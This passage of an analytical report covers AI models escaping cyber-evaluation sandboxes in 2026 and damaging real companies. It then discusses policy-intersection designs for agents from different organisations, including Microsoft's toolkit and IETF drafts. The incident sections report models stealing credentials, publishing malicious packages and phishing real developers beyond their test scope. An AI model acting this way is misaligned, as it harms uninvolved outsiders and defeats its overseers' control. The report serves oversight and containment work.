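Meta followed on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a CNN report in which a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular told Reuters, in a report carried by The News, that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

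After a Wall Street Journal report, Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular then attributed all four developers' breaches to the same issue.

| Developer | Date of the breaches | How the developer learned of them | Public confirmation |
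|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | May, according to Constantin | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | May, according to Constantin | Irregular told it in late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

The accounts differ on some details. Constantin places all the incidents in May, but Anthropic's earliest was in April. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary from October, says Irregular traced the disclosures to an issue in one evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The number of scenarios matters because an error in one would expose fewer tests than an error in the environment they all share.

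Irregular has published little that would settle this. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reported on 3 November that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, had disclosed few technical details. The 11,000-word essay he wrote in August was about the future of AI security.

### Who noticed and who was harmed

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its test environments and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found six in which Claude had broken into a real system. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. This sequence suggests that Irregular learned of the problem from a customer and not from its own monitoring. The two victims that Anthropic had been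 able to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

Anthropic's usual monitoring had also missed the breaches. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the company watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The breaches occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including even one of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Trying to reach an outside website from a test machine before the exercise began would have been a much easier way to find the open connection.

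Outsiders bore the direct harm. In the incident Anthropic considers most serious, Claude took credentials from a company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, then obtained that company's credentials and used them to go further into its infrastructure. In the third, a Claude model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

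OpenAI reported that its model had broken into a website whose name happened to match that of the fictional target, and that Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed its victim's internal systems. Google said that the three companies Gemini entered had suffered no harm, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

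None of the victims had agreed to take part in a test. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular and the three developers known at the time whether any victim was considering legal action. None answered. Irregular also declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. Google's case became public six weeks later.

The developers seem to have had different rules about disclosure. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported Google's statement that it did not need to announce its case because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google said Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. One of Anthropic's three models also stopped when it detected that its target was real, but Anthropic published that incident along with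 the others.

### A test with internet access by design

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of failure in the same month. It deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and it turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. AISI's prompt listed the networks that the models could attack and several systems that were off limits. According to OpenAI, the prompt did not explain how the models could use the open internet.

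The test began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused two, and another developer's models caused the rest. Martin reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities, inserted malicious code into a real software project and targeted real developers with phishing emails.

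Irregular's environment did not work as its operator intended, while AISI's did, at least for internet access, so the weakness at AISI was in the policy itself. AISI had a reason for the looser policy other than saving money. Bloomberg reports that both AISI and Lahav have argued that controlled access to realistic online environments may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities.

### New conditions for testing

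Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. The pause on internal tests was brief, but external tests of unreleased models stopped for "several weeks", Reuters reported, and had resumed by 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had also paused some higher-risk training.

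Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a common set of practices:

- By default, the test environment should have no outside connection except to the model itself, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation.
- The tester should first have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close human supervision.
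- The tester should confirm that the challenge can be solved, because a model faced with an impossible task often looks for other ways to complete it.
- The prompt should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment, which may be false.
- A monitor should follow each run, alert a person if the model goes out of bounds, and end the exercise.

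Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, so its own policy has largely become the shared policy for all these testers. There is still room to negotiate when a test needs internet access, because Anthropic and the tester will then decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model exceeds its scope. In July, Anthropic also promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors, but the August practices do not describe how it would check that testers comply.

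OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing, including how it agrees on scope, considers requests for internet access and sets expectations for isolation and monitoring. Irregular paused the affected tests, added safeguards to the environment and promised a white paper on containment. SC Media reports that Irregular later described further work on documenting set-ups, sharing forensic evidence and revalidating its environments. Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process.

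AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work, after tightening internet access, introducing real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests.

Three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published ten practices for AI training and evaluation on 16 October, which are voluntary and so do not set a binding minimum standard. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies tell organisations to design controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should confirm that containment works before restarting agents, and should bring in independent auditors.

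The problem extends beyond Irregular and beyond hacking tests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October involving another company, Trajectory Labs. During an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model behaves rather than how well it hacks, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but did not access private data. Anthropic wrote its practices for cyber evaluations, so testers who followed them only for those evaluations could still run other tests with weaker isolation.

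### Whether anyone bargained for a lower standard

The breaches show that a developer is exposed to its tester's mistakes, but not that any developer agreed with Irregular on a lower standard. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular have all said publicly that the tests were supposed to have no internet access, so the partners do not appear to have settled on the weaker of their standards. Lahav said that Irregular had not set up the isolation controls as intended.

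Cost does not explain the error very well either, though it drove the delivery firm's choice in the invented case. Lahav called the fix "very straightforward" and said Irregular had made it the same day. Checking every environment before every test would cost more than one repair, but keeping this connection closed evidently cost little.

Set-up errors also happen when a developer tests its models without a partner. Anthropic examined its own internal tests and found several misconfigured environments that models had made use of, although none of these cases led to a breach of outside systems.

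Lahav's explanation fits the race-to-the-bottom reading better. Bloomberg reports that Lahav attributed the breaches to human error and, in Bloomberg's paraphrase, "time pressures". Those pressures could have come from developers competing to release models, or from a tester taking on too much work. In either case, staff under pressure could have skipped steps without anyone changing the agreed standard.

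Anthropic tightened security on its own systems without doing the same for outside tests. From early April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic acknowledges that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". This looks like a pull towards the weaker partner's standard, but nothing public suggests that Irregular refused stricter terms or that Anthropic asked for them, so neglect is the more likely explanation.

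Constantin treats the episode more as a failure of supplier management than as evidence of what the models can do. That seems right about the cause, but managing a supplier includes deciding what to require and whether to check compliance, and those decisions could still have resulted from a bargain.

The testing contracts and their earlier drafts would be the best evidence. If a draft required a check before every run and the companies removed it to save money or meet a release date, they bargained the standard down. If the signed contract required the check and nobody did it, the policy was adequate but poorly carried out. If no draft included the check, that would suggest an oversight, or that each company relied on the other. Each company's requirements for its own comparable tests at the time would also be useful evidence.

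Set-up records would show who requested the configuration, who approved it and whether anyone changed it under a deadline. SC Media argues that every evaluation should leave such a record, and that a customer should be able to find out months later whether its tests used a faulty configuration. Testing contracts usually cover targets, excluded systems and stop conditions, but rest on the assumption that the environment works as both parties believe.

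The same error affected all four of Irregular's customers, so comparing their contracts is useful. If some contracts were stricter than others but gave no more protection, the written terms probably mattered less than how Irregular carried them out.

### What the stricter policy would have changed

A stricter-of-two rule would have made no difference to internet access in the Irregular tests. If both companies' policies prohibit access, the stricter one does too, and Irregular could still have left the connection open by mistake.

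The rule could have helped with checking. Suppose one company required a test of the isolation before every run and the other did not. The rule would have extended that requirement to the joint system, and one properly conducted test could have found the fault. But because either company could have run the test, each might have left it to the other, so the shared policy also has to name who runs it.

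However, there may have been no stricter policy to adopt. Anthropic says it was relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. If Irregular's policy was no better, the stricter of the two would have had the same gap.

The rule would have had more effect on the AISI test. If a developer's own policy had prohibited internet access in hacking tests, the rule would have kept the models offline and prevented most of the harm, but AISI would have learned less about how the models behave in realistic conditions. Anthropic says most of its own evaluations had no internet connection, but this doesn't show whether it had a firm policy or just a usual practice.

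A stricter-of-two rule should compare the tester's policy with the one the developer applies to its own hacking tests, rather than with the developer's policy for released models. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did in the Irregular tests. Using the policy for released models would have turned those safeguards on and prevented the breaches, but the tests could not then have measured what the model can do without them.

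## Microsoft's toolkit: both organisations must permit an action

The Irregular tests did not run as the companies had intended. Software can help narrow the gap between a policy and what happens by checking the policy each time an agent acts. On 2 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package that does this. When an agent tries to read a file, send a message or place an order, the toolkit's policy engine compares the attempt with written rules and allows or blocks it. The engine is ordinary software that always gives the same answer for the same attempt, and the language model plays no part in the decision.

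This is fairly simple when one organisation owns both the agent and the tool it is trying to use. When different organisations own them, the toolkit's developers have to decide whose rules apply.

### From one policy to two

GitHub user imran-siddique wrote in *feat* (issue 93 on the project's public tracker) that the toolkit originally enforced only the receiving organisation's policy. If a Microsoft agent called a partner's agent, only the partner applied rules about personal data, and Microsoft had no way to add its own. The toolkit recorded which organisation an agent belonged to but never used that information when it applied a policy.

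In the invented case of the retailer and the delivery firm, the standard would have depended on which firm's agent made the call. The delivery firm's laxer policy would have governed calls from the retailer's agent, and the retailer's stricter policy would have governed calls from the delivery firm's agent.

In March 2026 ArokyaMatthew, a first-time contributor, proposed a fix in pull request 343, *feat(governance): cross-organizational federation governance model*. (A pull request is a proposed code change that the project's maintainers can merge or decline.) The fix would check the policies of both organisations, with the rule "most restrictive wins". A refusal from either side would block the call, and so would a missing policy.

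The proposal also let an organisation delegate part of its policy. For example, the retailer could accept the delivery firm's checks on personal data in place of its own. A delegation could lift only the delegating organisation's own refusals, so neither company could waive the other's rules. But a company under commercial pressure could easily use delegation to waive its own rules.

The maintainers had meanwhile merged a rival contribution, pull request 362, which allowed every request from a trusted organisation. Under that rule, a retailer that trusted the delivery firm would have accepted any request from the firm's agent, even if an attacker had taken the agent over. On 24 March imran-siddique removed the code, calling its default "dangerous" and noting that it duplicated ArokyaMatthew's work.

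The reviewer of pull request 343, imran-siddique, approved of its approach but asked for three fixes before merging. Two were to handle policy files that the software could not read and to test the code that loads policy files. The reviewer also suggested telling users that only administrators should be able to edit these files, since anyone who can edit them can change what the organisation permits. The pull request was still open on 25 March.

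### The April design

A month later the project had a broader design, ADR 0008, dated 24 April and marked "proposed". An ADR, or architecture decision record, is a short document that sets out a design choice and the reasons for it. In ADR 0008, X is the organisation with the agent and Y is the organisation with the tool.

By default, the toolkit combines policies by *intersection*, permitting an action only if every policy permits it. Microsoft reasons that Y should govern access to its tool, X should govern what its agent may do, and neither should be able to override the other. The two organisations don't have to negotiate a common text or keep a shared database of rules.

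In Microsoft's *ADR 0007* (2026), the agent first has to show which organisation it belongs to. X publishes its public keys at a standard address on its own website, and Y uses them to check the signature on the agent's identity token, a credential that lasts fifteen minutes. By default, Y accepts only organisations on its list of partners.

The agent can also attach *policy claims* signed by X. These state the purposes for which the agent may act, the countries where its data may be processed and the highest level of trust at which it may operate. Y evaluates its own policy and X's claims, and lets the call proceed only if both allow it. Because Y does the evaluation, it doesn't have to show X its full policy.

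An intersection also avoids having to decide which policy is stricter overall, because the software checks each call against both. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for the toolkit's engine, includes a test that counts one policy as stricter than another only if it is at least as tight on each of nine settings and tighter on at least one. This test often can't rank two policies, since each may be tighter on a different setting. One of the nine settings is the number of text patterns a policy blocks, so a policy that blocks two harmless words counts as "stricter" than an otherwise identical one that blocks only the word "password".

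### A call that the delivery firm refuses

Suppose the retailer's agent asks the delivery firm's tool to plan a route for 400 customers. The retailer's policy lets its agent share addresses for deliveries. The delivery firm's policy blocks any request with more than 100 addresses.

The retailer's agent gives the request a tracking number and attaches its identity token and the retailer's claims, which list delivery as a permitted purpose. The retailer's system makes a signed record of the request. The delivery firm's software verifies the signatures and finds nothing in the retailer's claims that forbids the request. It then applies the delivery firm's own policy and refuses the request because it contains too many addresses.

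The refusal carries one of four codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| agent_policy_deny | X's policy forbids the call |
| tool_policy_deny | Y's policy forbids the call |
| policy_conflict | Each policy would allow the call, but their conditions conflict |
| policy_unavailable | The software could not evaluate a policy, for example because it timed out |

Here the code is the second one. The refusal also includes the time, a unique number and a short message, which must not reveal the details of the rule. The retailer's staff can tell that the delivery firm's policy blocked the call, but not that the limit is 100. To find out more, they have to give the unique number to the delivery firm, whose staff can look up the refusal in their own logs. Microsoft acknowledges that this makes refusals harder to diagnose.

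The secrecy is also incomplete. Unless the delivery firm restricted retries, an agent could find the limit in about nine calls by trying different numbers of addresses and halving the range each time.

The third code covers the incompatible conditions described in *Cross-Domain Governance*. Suppose the retailer permits the call only if its data stays in Ireland, and the delivery firm permits it only if the data goes to the United States. Both conditions can't be met, so the software refuses the call instead of leaving it ungoverned.

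Each company keeps a signed record of the call. The delivery firm's record includes a hash of the retailer's record, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the retailer's record. An auditor with both records can confirm that they belong together and that the retailer's came first. The companies can also publish the hashes in a public log while keeping the records private.

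This would help investigators reconstruct what happened between the companies, if both records still exist. ADR 0008 doesn't set a minimum period for keeping them. In the hardware purchase, the supplier could still delete its messages after thirty days, and a fingerprint in a public log would prove that a record had existed but not show its contents. Microsoft designed the records partly to meet the EU AI Act's record-keeping duties. ADR 0008 gives their start date as 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review.

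### When one partner changes its policy

Under ADR 0008, a tighter policy should take effect on the next call, because a copy of the old policy could allow something that is now forbidden. A looser policy can take effect later, since the delay only makes people wait to use the new permission.

Y publishes a summary of its policy, with a version number, the purposes it accepts and the countries where it processes data. X's agents keep a copy for five minutes by default. When Y tightens its policy, it raises the lowest version number that it will accept. An agent with an older copy then gets an error and has to fetch the new summary before trying again. When Y loosens its policy, it leaves that number unchanged and lets the old copies expire. Calls already in progress can finish under the old policy, but Y can stop a long-running call once its policy period ends and make the agent start again.

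Microsoft describes this version check only for Y's policy. X sends its restrictions in signed claims, which remain valid for as long as the identity token does.

Suppose the retailer issues claims at 10:00 that let its agent share addresses for deliveries and customer surveys, and the delivery firm accepts both purposes. At 10:05 the retailer bans surveys. If the agent collects new claims and then sends a survey request, the delivery firm's software refuses the request with the first code in the table. But if the agent still has the claims from 10:00, the delivery firm could accept a survey request until 10:15, because the signature is valid and the claims don't show that the retailer has changed its policy.

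The retailer can close this gap by running the toolkit on its own side and blocking survey requests before they leave. It could also revoke the key that signed the old claims. In Microsoft's design, partners check a published list of revoked keys whenever they verify a token. But revoking the key would cancel everything signed with it, so it might stop the deliveries as well as the surveys.

One company's looser policy can also be a problem for its partner. If the delivery firm starts processing data in a second country, it has relaxed its own policy, so the retailer's agents may not receive the update for five minutes. A retailer that prohibits processing in that country needs to know immediately. The retailer's claims list the countries it permits, so the delivery firm's software should still refuse the call, but for those five minutes the retailer relies on the delivery firm's check alone.

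### A third organisation

Suppose the delivery firm gets its maps from a third company. By default, the retailer's trust in the delivery firm does not extend to the mapping company, and the delivery firm cannot extend it on the retailer's behalf.

The retailer and the mapping company can both opt in to a longer chain. The delivery firm may introduce them but cannot approve the relationship. The first version of the design allows at most two steps. The retailer's agent then gets the lowest level of trust in the chain, which is a stricter-of-two rule applied to trust levels.

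Microsoft concedes that this approach does not scale to large open networks. If ten organisations all wanted to deal with one another, they would need 45 separate relationships. Applying more policies to each call would also increase the chance that one of them blocks something useful.

These limits determine whether the retailer's agent can call the mapping company's tool, but they don't cover the delivery firm's own agent passing the retailer's customer addresses to the mapping company. That would be a separate call, subject to the delivery firm's and the mapping company's policies, and ADR 0008 doesn't require it to carry the retailer's claims. The project has left the detailed rules on data boundaries and longer chains for later records.

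### What the check leaves to trust

Because the delivery firm runs the check, the retailer has to trust it to apply the retailer's claims. A dishonest or badly maintained tool could ignore them and return a normal answer, and the delivery firm's signed record does not prove that its software ran the comparison. The firm may also lose business each time it refuses a call, which gives it a reason not to refuse. The retailer can still veto a call before sending it, but once the addresses arrive, only the delivery firm can control what they are used for and where.

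The delivery firm takes less risk in relying on the retailer. X's claims are self-declared, and the signature proves that the retailer issued them, not that they match the policy the retailer applies to its own systems. If the claims are too loose, the delivery firm's own policy still protects it. The retailer's customers are more exposed. As in the invented case, a retailer that wants to win a partner could issue loose claims for that partnership and keep a strict policy everywhere else.

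The retailer could also send no claims, since ADR 0008 makes them optional. Pull request 343 would have refused a call when either organisation's policy was missing, but ADR 0008 has no such rule for missing claims. If the delivery firm's software treated their absence as permission, the partners would return to the arrangement criticised in issue 93.

The claims also cover only some of the controls that partners disagree about. They have no fields for spending limits, human approval or how long to keep records, so the manufacturer in the hardware purchase could not use them to tell the supplier that a person must approve orders above $10,000. The manufacturer could hold its own agent to that rule, but it would not need ADR 0008 to do so.

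Microsoft says that an intersection fits the toolkit's practice of denying by default, but under the draft engine specification the engine does not always do so. It denies an action if an error occurs, yet allows it if nobody has loaded a policy, and a policy file's default setting allows anything that its rules don't mention. If both companies kept those settings, an action that neither had thought about would pass both checks.

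The design also sets no minimum standard. If the retailer and the delivery firm both allow bulk exports of customer records, so does the intersection. Within a single organisation, the toolkit can enforce a minimum. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 35*, the head of security writes a baseline that forbids any export of personal data. When another team adds a rule that would permit it, the engine logs a warning and ignores the new rule. No one has the authority to impose such a baseline on two independent companies. A marketplace or an industry association could perhaps write one for its members, but the members would have to accept it first.

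The two-policy check changes where negotiations start. If the companies reach no agreement, the stricter answer applies to each call, and the laxer partner has to persuade the other to loosen its policy. That helps if the companies would otherwise have adopted the weaker standard through inattention. It helps much less if the retailer would loosen its own policy to keep the delivery firm as a partner, because the software applies whatever policy it is given.

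Some harmful behaviour would pass however strict the two policies were. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, points out that Microsoft's toolkit does not connect actions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as reading a database and then sending a message. In a joint system, the first action could happen at one company and the second at the other, which would make the combination even harder for either company to notice.

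### Two proposals for an internet standard

Other engineers have submitted drafts on this problem to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the two closest to ADR 0008 are proposals by individuals that the IETF has not adopted.

*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) proposes a gateway at the edge of each organisation. The gateway checks an agent's request against policy and exchanges the agent's token for one that works only at the destination and carries only the access needed there. X's gateway can enforce X's policy before the request leaves, so X relies less on Y than when Y alone combines the policies. X still cannot control what Y does with the data afterwards.

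King and colleagues also set some technical minimums. For example, an agent must prove that it holds the private key belonging to its credential, so that a thief cannot use a copied credential without the key. These minimums concern identity, and each organisation still decides what agents may do. The draft dates from March 2026 and was due to expire on 16 September.

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026, version dated 31 August) lists what a solution should achieve without proposing one. The list overlaps with ADR 0008. Y should be able to decide without contacting X during the call, because contacting X takes time, fails if X's systems are down and tells X each time its agent's authority is used. An agent that passes authority to another should only be able to narrow that authority, and Y should be able to check this from what it receives, however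 long the chain of agents. ADR 0008 puts off most of that problem.

Reece wants Y to be able to verify an organisation with which it has no prior agreement, whereas the toolkit relies by default on a list of approved partners. Reece accepts that no protocol can remove the need to first establish that a key belongs to the company it names. With a partner list, someone must take that step deliberately, but organisations not on the list are shut out.

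Reece goes well beyond the toolkit's claims about human approval. An organisation could mark a type of action as needing a person's approval, and that requirement would be passed on with the agent's authority. Agents further down the chain could make it stricter but never remove it. Each approval would cover one specific action, including its details, and could be used only once. The manufacturer's $10,000 rule could then apply in the supplier's system, which would refuse the $30,000 order without proof that someone at the manufacturer had approved it. The supplier would still not need an approver of its own.

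Reece adds a second kind of intersection, between the agent's authority and the rights of the person it acts for. Suppose the retailer's agent may look up any delivery, but the clerk using it may see only those in Leeds. A request about a customer in Bristol should fail, even though the agent is permitted to make that type of request. Without this check, someone could trick the agent into using its broad access on the wrong person's records. ADR 0008's claims describe what the agent may do but have no field for the clerk.

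The draft also deals with outdated permissions, like the claims that the retailer's agent still held after the ban on surveys. Y would have to track the age of its information about cancelled permissions and be able to refuse calls once that information passed a set age. A cancelled permission could still work for a limited time, much as it can under Microsoft's fifteen-minute expiry.

### What Microsoft has released

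In early June 2026, Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, the project's index of designs, still listed ADR 0008 as proposed and under review. A design with that status may already have been built. The index gave ADR 0007 the same status, although that design's method for verifying another organisation's agents had shipped in version 3.6.0 in May, according to Microsoft's *Releases*. However, the release notes up to version 4.1.0, published on 9 June, mention nothing that evaluates two organisations' policies together.

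Microsoft may have kept part of pull request 343. According to its *Changelog* (2026), the version released on 8 March sorted policies into three levels (global, tenant and agent). Microsoft's draft engine specification of 16 May has a fourth, organisation, in the position ArokyaMatthew had proposed. But these levels help one engine choose between rules it already holds, and do not bring in a partner's policy. By default the engine applies the rule with the highest priority, so a refusal automatically overrides other rules only if the operator selects that option.

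Microsoft labels the toolkit's releases as previews that may change in ways that break existing systems. Rubinlake assessed versions up to 4.1.0 but had no production deployments to draw on. It reported that independent testers had published 15 ways to bypass the toolkit's controls.

Two companies could still get much of the effect of ADR 0008 from the June release if each ran the toolkit on its own side. The retailer would check what its agent sends, and the delivery firm would check what its tool receives. A call would go through only if both engines allowed it. The retailer could then apply its own policy to outgoing calls without trusting the delivery firm to do so, but it would have to rely on the contract for any limits on what the delivery firm does with the addresses once it has them.

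## Working out the stricter policy, control by control

Microsoft's proposed design checks each call against two companies' policies, so nobody has to write a combined one. Companies can also work out a combined policy before their agents start. Staff then know what the joint system may do, and they can find conflicts that would otherwise appear only once the agents were running. Researchers tried combining policies in advance for instant messaging long before companies began connecting AI agents.

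### Two message servers

*Semantic Policy Enforcement and Reconciliation for Information Exchange in XMPP* (2011) describes software that Ulicny, Ng and colleagues built under a US Army contract. In XMPP, the messaging system they used, each organisation runs its own server, and no central server can impose a policy on the others. The software inspected every message that a server sent or received. Any rule that denied a message overrode the rules that allowed it, and the software dropped messages that no rule allowed.

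In one demonstration, each server enforced its own deliberately simple rules about when people could chat, and the servers did not exchange policies. The first server let women chat on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. The second let people whose addresses began with A to L chat on Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays. Amy, on the first server, could therefore chat with Brenda, on the second, only on Tuesdays, the only day both policies allowed.

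In another demonstration, the servers did exchange policies. When a user of the first server asked to join a chatroom on the second, the first server requested the second's policy. It then worked out a *reconciled policy*, one that satisfied both policies, and sent it back. Both servers enforced it. The first server let only men join chatrooms and the second let anyone join, so the reconciled policy was the same as the first server's, the more restrictive of the two.

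This case was easy because the second server would admit everyone the first would. VIStology, the company where most of the researchers worked, acknowledges on its web page *Two Policies, One Exchange* that the paper gives no general method for reconciling policies. The rule of requiring both policies' conditions appeared only in the conference talk. The paper also reports no measurements of how well the software performed.

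The researchers also assumed that the partners were equals, so neither policy took precedence over the other. This assumption rules out cases like a large marketplace dictating terms to its sellers. They claimed to reconcile policies "when possible" but never defined when policies cannot be reconciled.

### Showing a partner the whole policy

The exchange also required each server to give the other its full policy. Ulicny and colleagues recognised that this could reveal secrets. In their example, a university lets only admitted students register for an online bulletin board. An applicant who learned of this rule could try to register and find out the admission decision before the university announced it. VIStology adds that the policies of military coalitions are often classified. A company might worry too, because a fraudster could exploit a policy that shows which payments need no approval.

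Partners can avoid most of this disclosure by checking each action separately, as in Microsoft's design. If they want a combined policy, they could give both policies to a third party, which would report only the combination and any conflicts.

Even the combined policy reveals something about each partner's own policy. If one company requires approval for payments above $5,000 and learns that the combined limit is $1,000, it knows that its partner's limit is exactly $1,000. The partner learns only that the other company's limit is $1,000 or higher. Under a stricter-of-two rule, the laxer partner therefore learns more about the stricter one than the stricter one learns about it.

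Partners may also describe the same thing in different words. In another demonstration, the two servers stored user data in different formats, and the software automatically matched fields such as "nick" and "nickname". It found eight matches at a 90% confidence threshold. The researchers called the example "rather trivial" and noted that people usually have to correct such matches by hand. Matching similar names would not solve the opposite problem, where two companies use the same word, such as "authorised", to mean different things.

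### Ranking two policies

One policy is *at least as strict* as another if it permits no action that the other forbids and drops no duty that the other imposes. In symbols, let A(P) be the actions that policy P permits and D(P) the duties it imposes. P is at least as strict as Q if

A(P) ⊆ A(Q) and D(Q) ⊆ D(P).

A chatroom policy that admits only men is at least as strict as one that admits everyone. But many pairs of policies cannot be ranked by strictness, as in Microsoft's test of nine settings.

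Suppose a bank and an insurer share an agent that pays customers' claims. Their policies differ on three controls.

| Control | Bank | Insurer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Above $1,000 | Above $5,000 | Above $1,000 |
| Second reviewer | Never | Above $5,000 | Above $5,000 |
| Location of data | EU only | Any region | EU only |

If the companies adopt the bank's policy in full, one person can approve a $50,000 payment. If they adopt the insurer's, the agent can pay $4,000 without approval and send customers' data outside the EU. Taking the stricter version of each control keeps the lower approval threshold, the second reviewer and the EU restriction.

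The result depends on how the companies divide a policy into controls. Suppose they treat the approval threshold and the number of reviewers as separate controls and take the stricter value of each. Every payment above $1,000 then needs two reviewers. That is stricter than necessary for a $2,000 payment, which needs one reviewer under the bank's policy and none under the insurer's. The companies can avoid this by comparing how many reviewers each policy requires for a payment of a given size and using the higher number. The combined policy then requires no reviewers for payments up to $1,000, one for payments above $1,000 and up to $5,000, and two for larger payments.

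### Duties that conflict

Suppose the bank also deletes customer data after 30 days, while the insurer keeps full transcripts of the agent's work, including customer data, for a year. The bank's rule is stricter about privacy and the insurer's is stricter about evidence. After day 30, the companies cannot obey both rules for the same transcript.

This problem can arise only when policies impose duties to act, because companies can satisfy any number of prohibitions by doing nothing. Here, both duties apply only once a transcript contains customer data, so the companies could satisfy both by keeping customer data out of the transcripts. If the agent cannot pay claims that way, the only policy at least as strict as both companies' policies is not to run the agent.

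The companies might instead remove customers' details from each transcript after 30 days and keep the rest. That works only if the insurer accepts an edited transcript as a full one and the bank agrees that what remains is no longer customer data. People at both companies would have to decide what each rule is for, which they can't work out from the stricter-of-two rule.

The bank and the insurer would do better to settle this before launch. If each company only enforced its own policy as the agent worked, the conflict would first appear on day 30, after a month of transcripts had built up, when the bank's software tried to delete one that the insurer's software was protecting.

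Ulicny and colleagues' software sorted actions into classes that could be used to test for such conflicts, although their paper does not use them this way. Every obligatory action also counted as permissible, and no prohibited action did. If one policy requires deleting a transcript and the other prohibits it, a program that holds both policies can therefore derive a contradiction.

### Rules for combining each control

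Researchers in 2026 set out more general rules for AI agents. They focused mostly on policies inside one organisation, but the rules would work the same way for two companies that wrote their policies in a common format.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap that Rubinlake found in Microsoft's toolkit, where steps that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. It describes a system for agents that use several tools in one session. The system combines the policies of all the requested tools before the session starts, and blocks the session if they are incompatible.

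*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers a company whose platform, teams, users and agents all have policies, and an agent that passes work to another agent, which might have looser permissions. In both cases, the most restrictive value of each control applies.

| Control | Combined value | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Security or sensitivity level | The higher level | Both |
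| Permitted tools | Only tools that both policies permit | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Budget | The smaller budget | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Human approval | Required if either policy requires it | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Records to keep | Everything that either policy requires | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Network zones | Only zones that both policies permit | Schneider and colleagues |
| Ban on sending data out | Applies if either policy has it | Schneider and colleagues |
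| Length of session | The shorter limit | Schneider and colleagues |

These rules also need a convention for controls that a policy does not mention. In Schneider and colleagues' system, if one policy omits a control, the other policies determine it. The 2011 message servers treated an omission as a refusal. If the bank's policy did not mention weekend payments, the first convention would apply the insurer's policy and the second would block the payments. Two companies that follow different conventions could interpret the same combined policy differently.

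Some combinations of policies leave no permitted option. Schneider and colleagues reject a set of tools if no network zone is acceptable to all of them, which gives a definite test for failure on that control. They point out that checking the tools in pairs is not enough. Suppose the bank allows data in Ireland and Germany, the insurer in Germany and France, and a claims adjuster in France and Ireland. Each pair has a country in common, but no country is acceptable to all three. If the companies had signed only two-party agreements, they might not notice the conflict until all three tried to work on the same claim.

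Taking the smaller of two budgets can also fail to limit total spending. If an agent with $10 left calls three others at once, and each may spend up to $10, they could spend $30 between them. Tripathi and colleagues therefore add a rule that the total reserved for all the agents cannot exceed what the first agent had left.

### Why the combination keeps every restriction

Tripathi and colleagues prove two theorems about their combining rule. They write a policy as a list of seven items:

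P = (p, T, Θ, B, Q, h, E).

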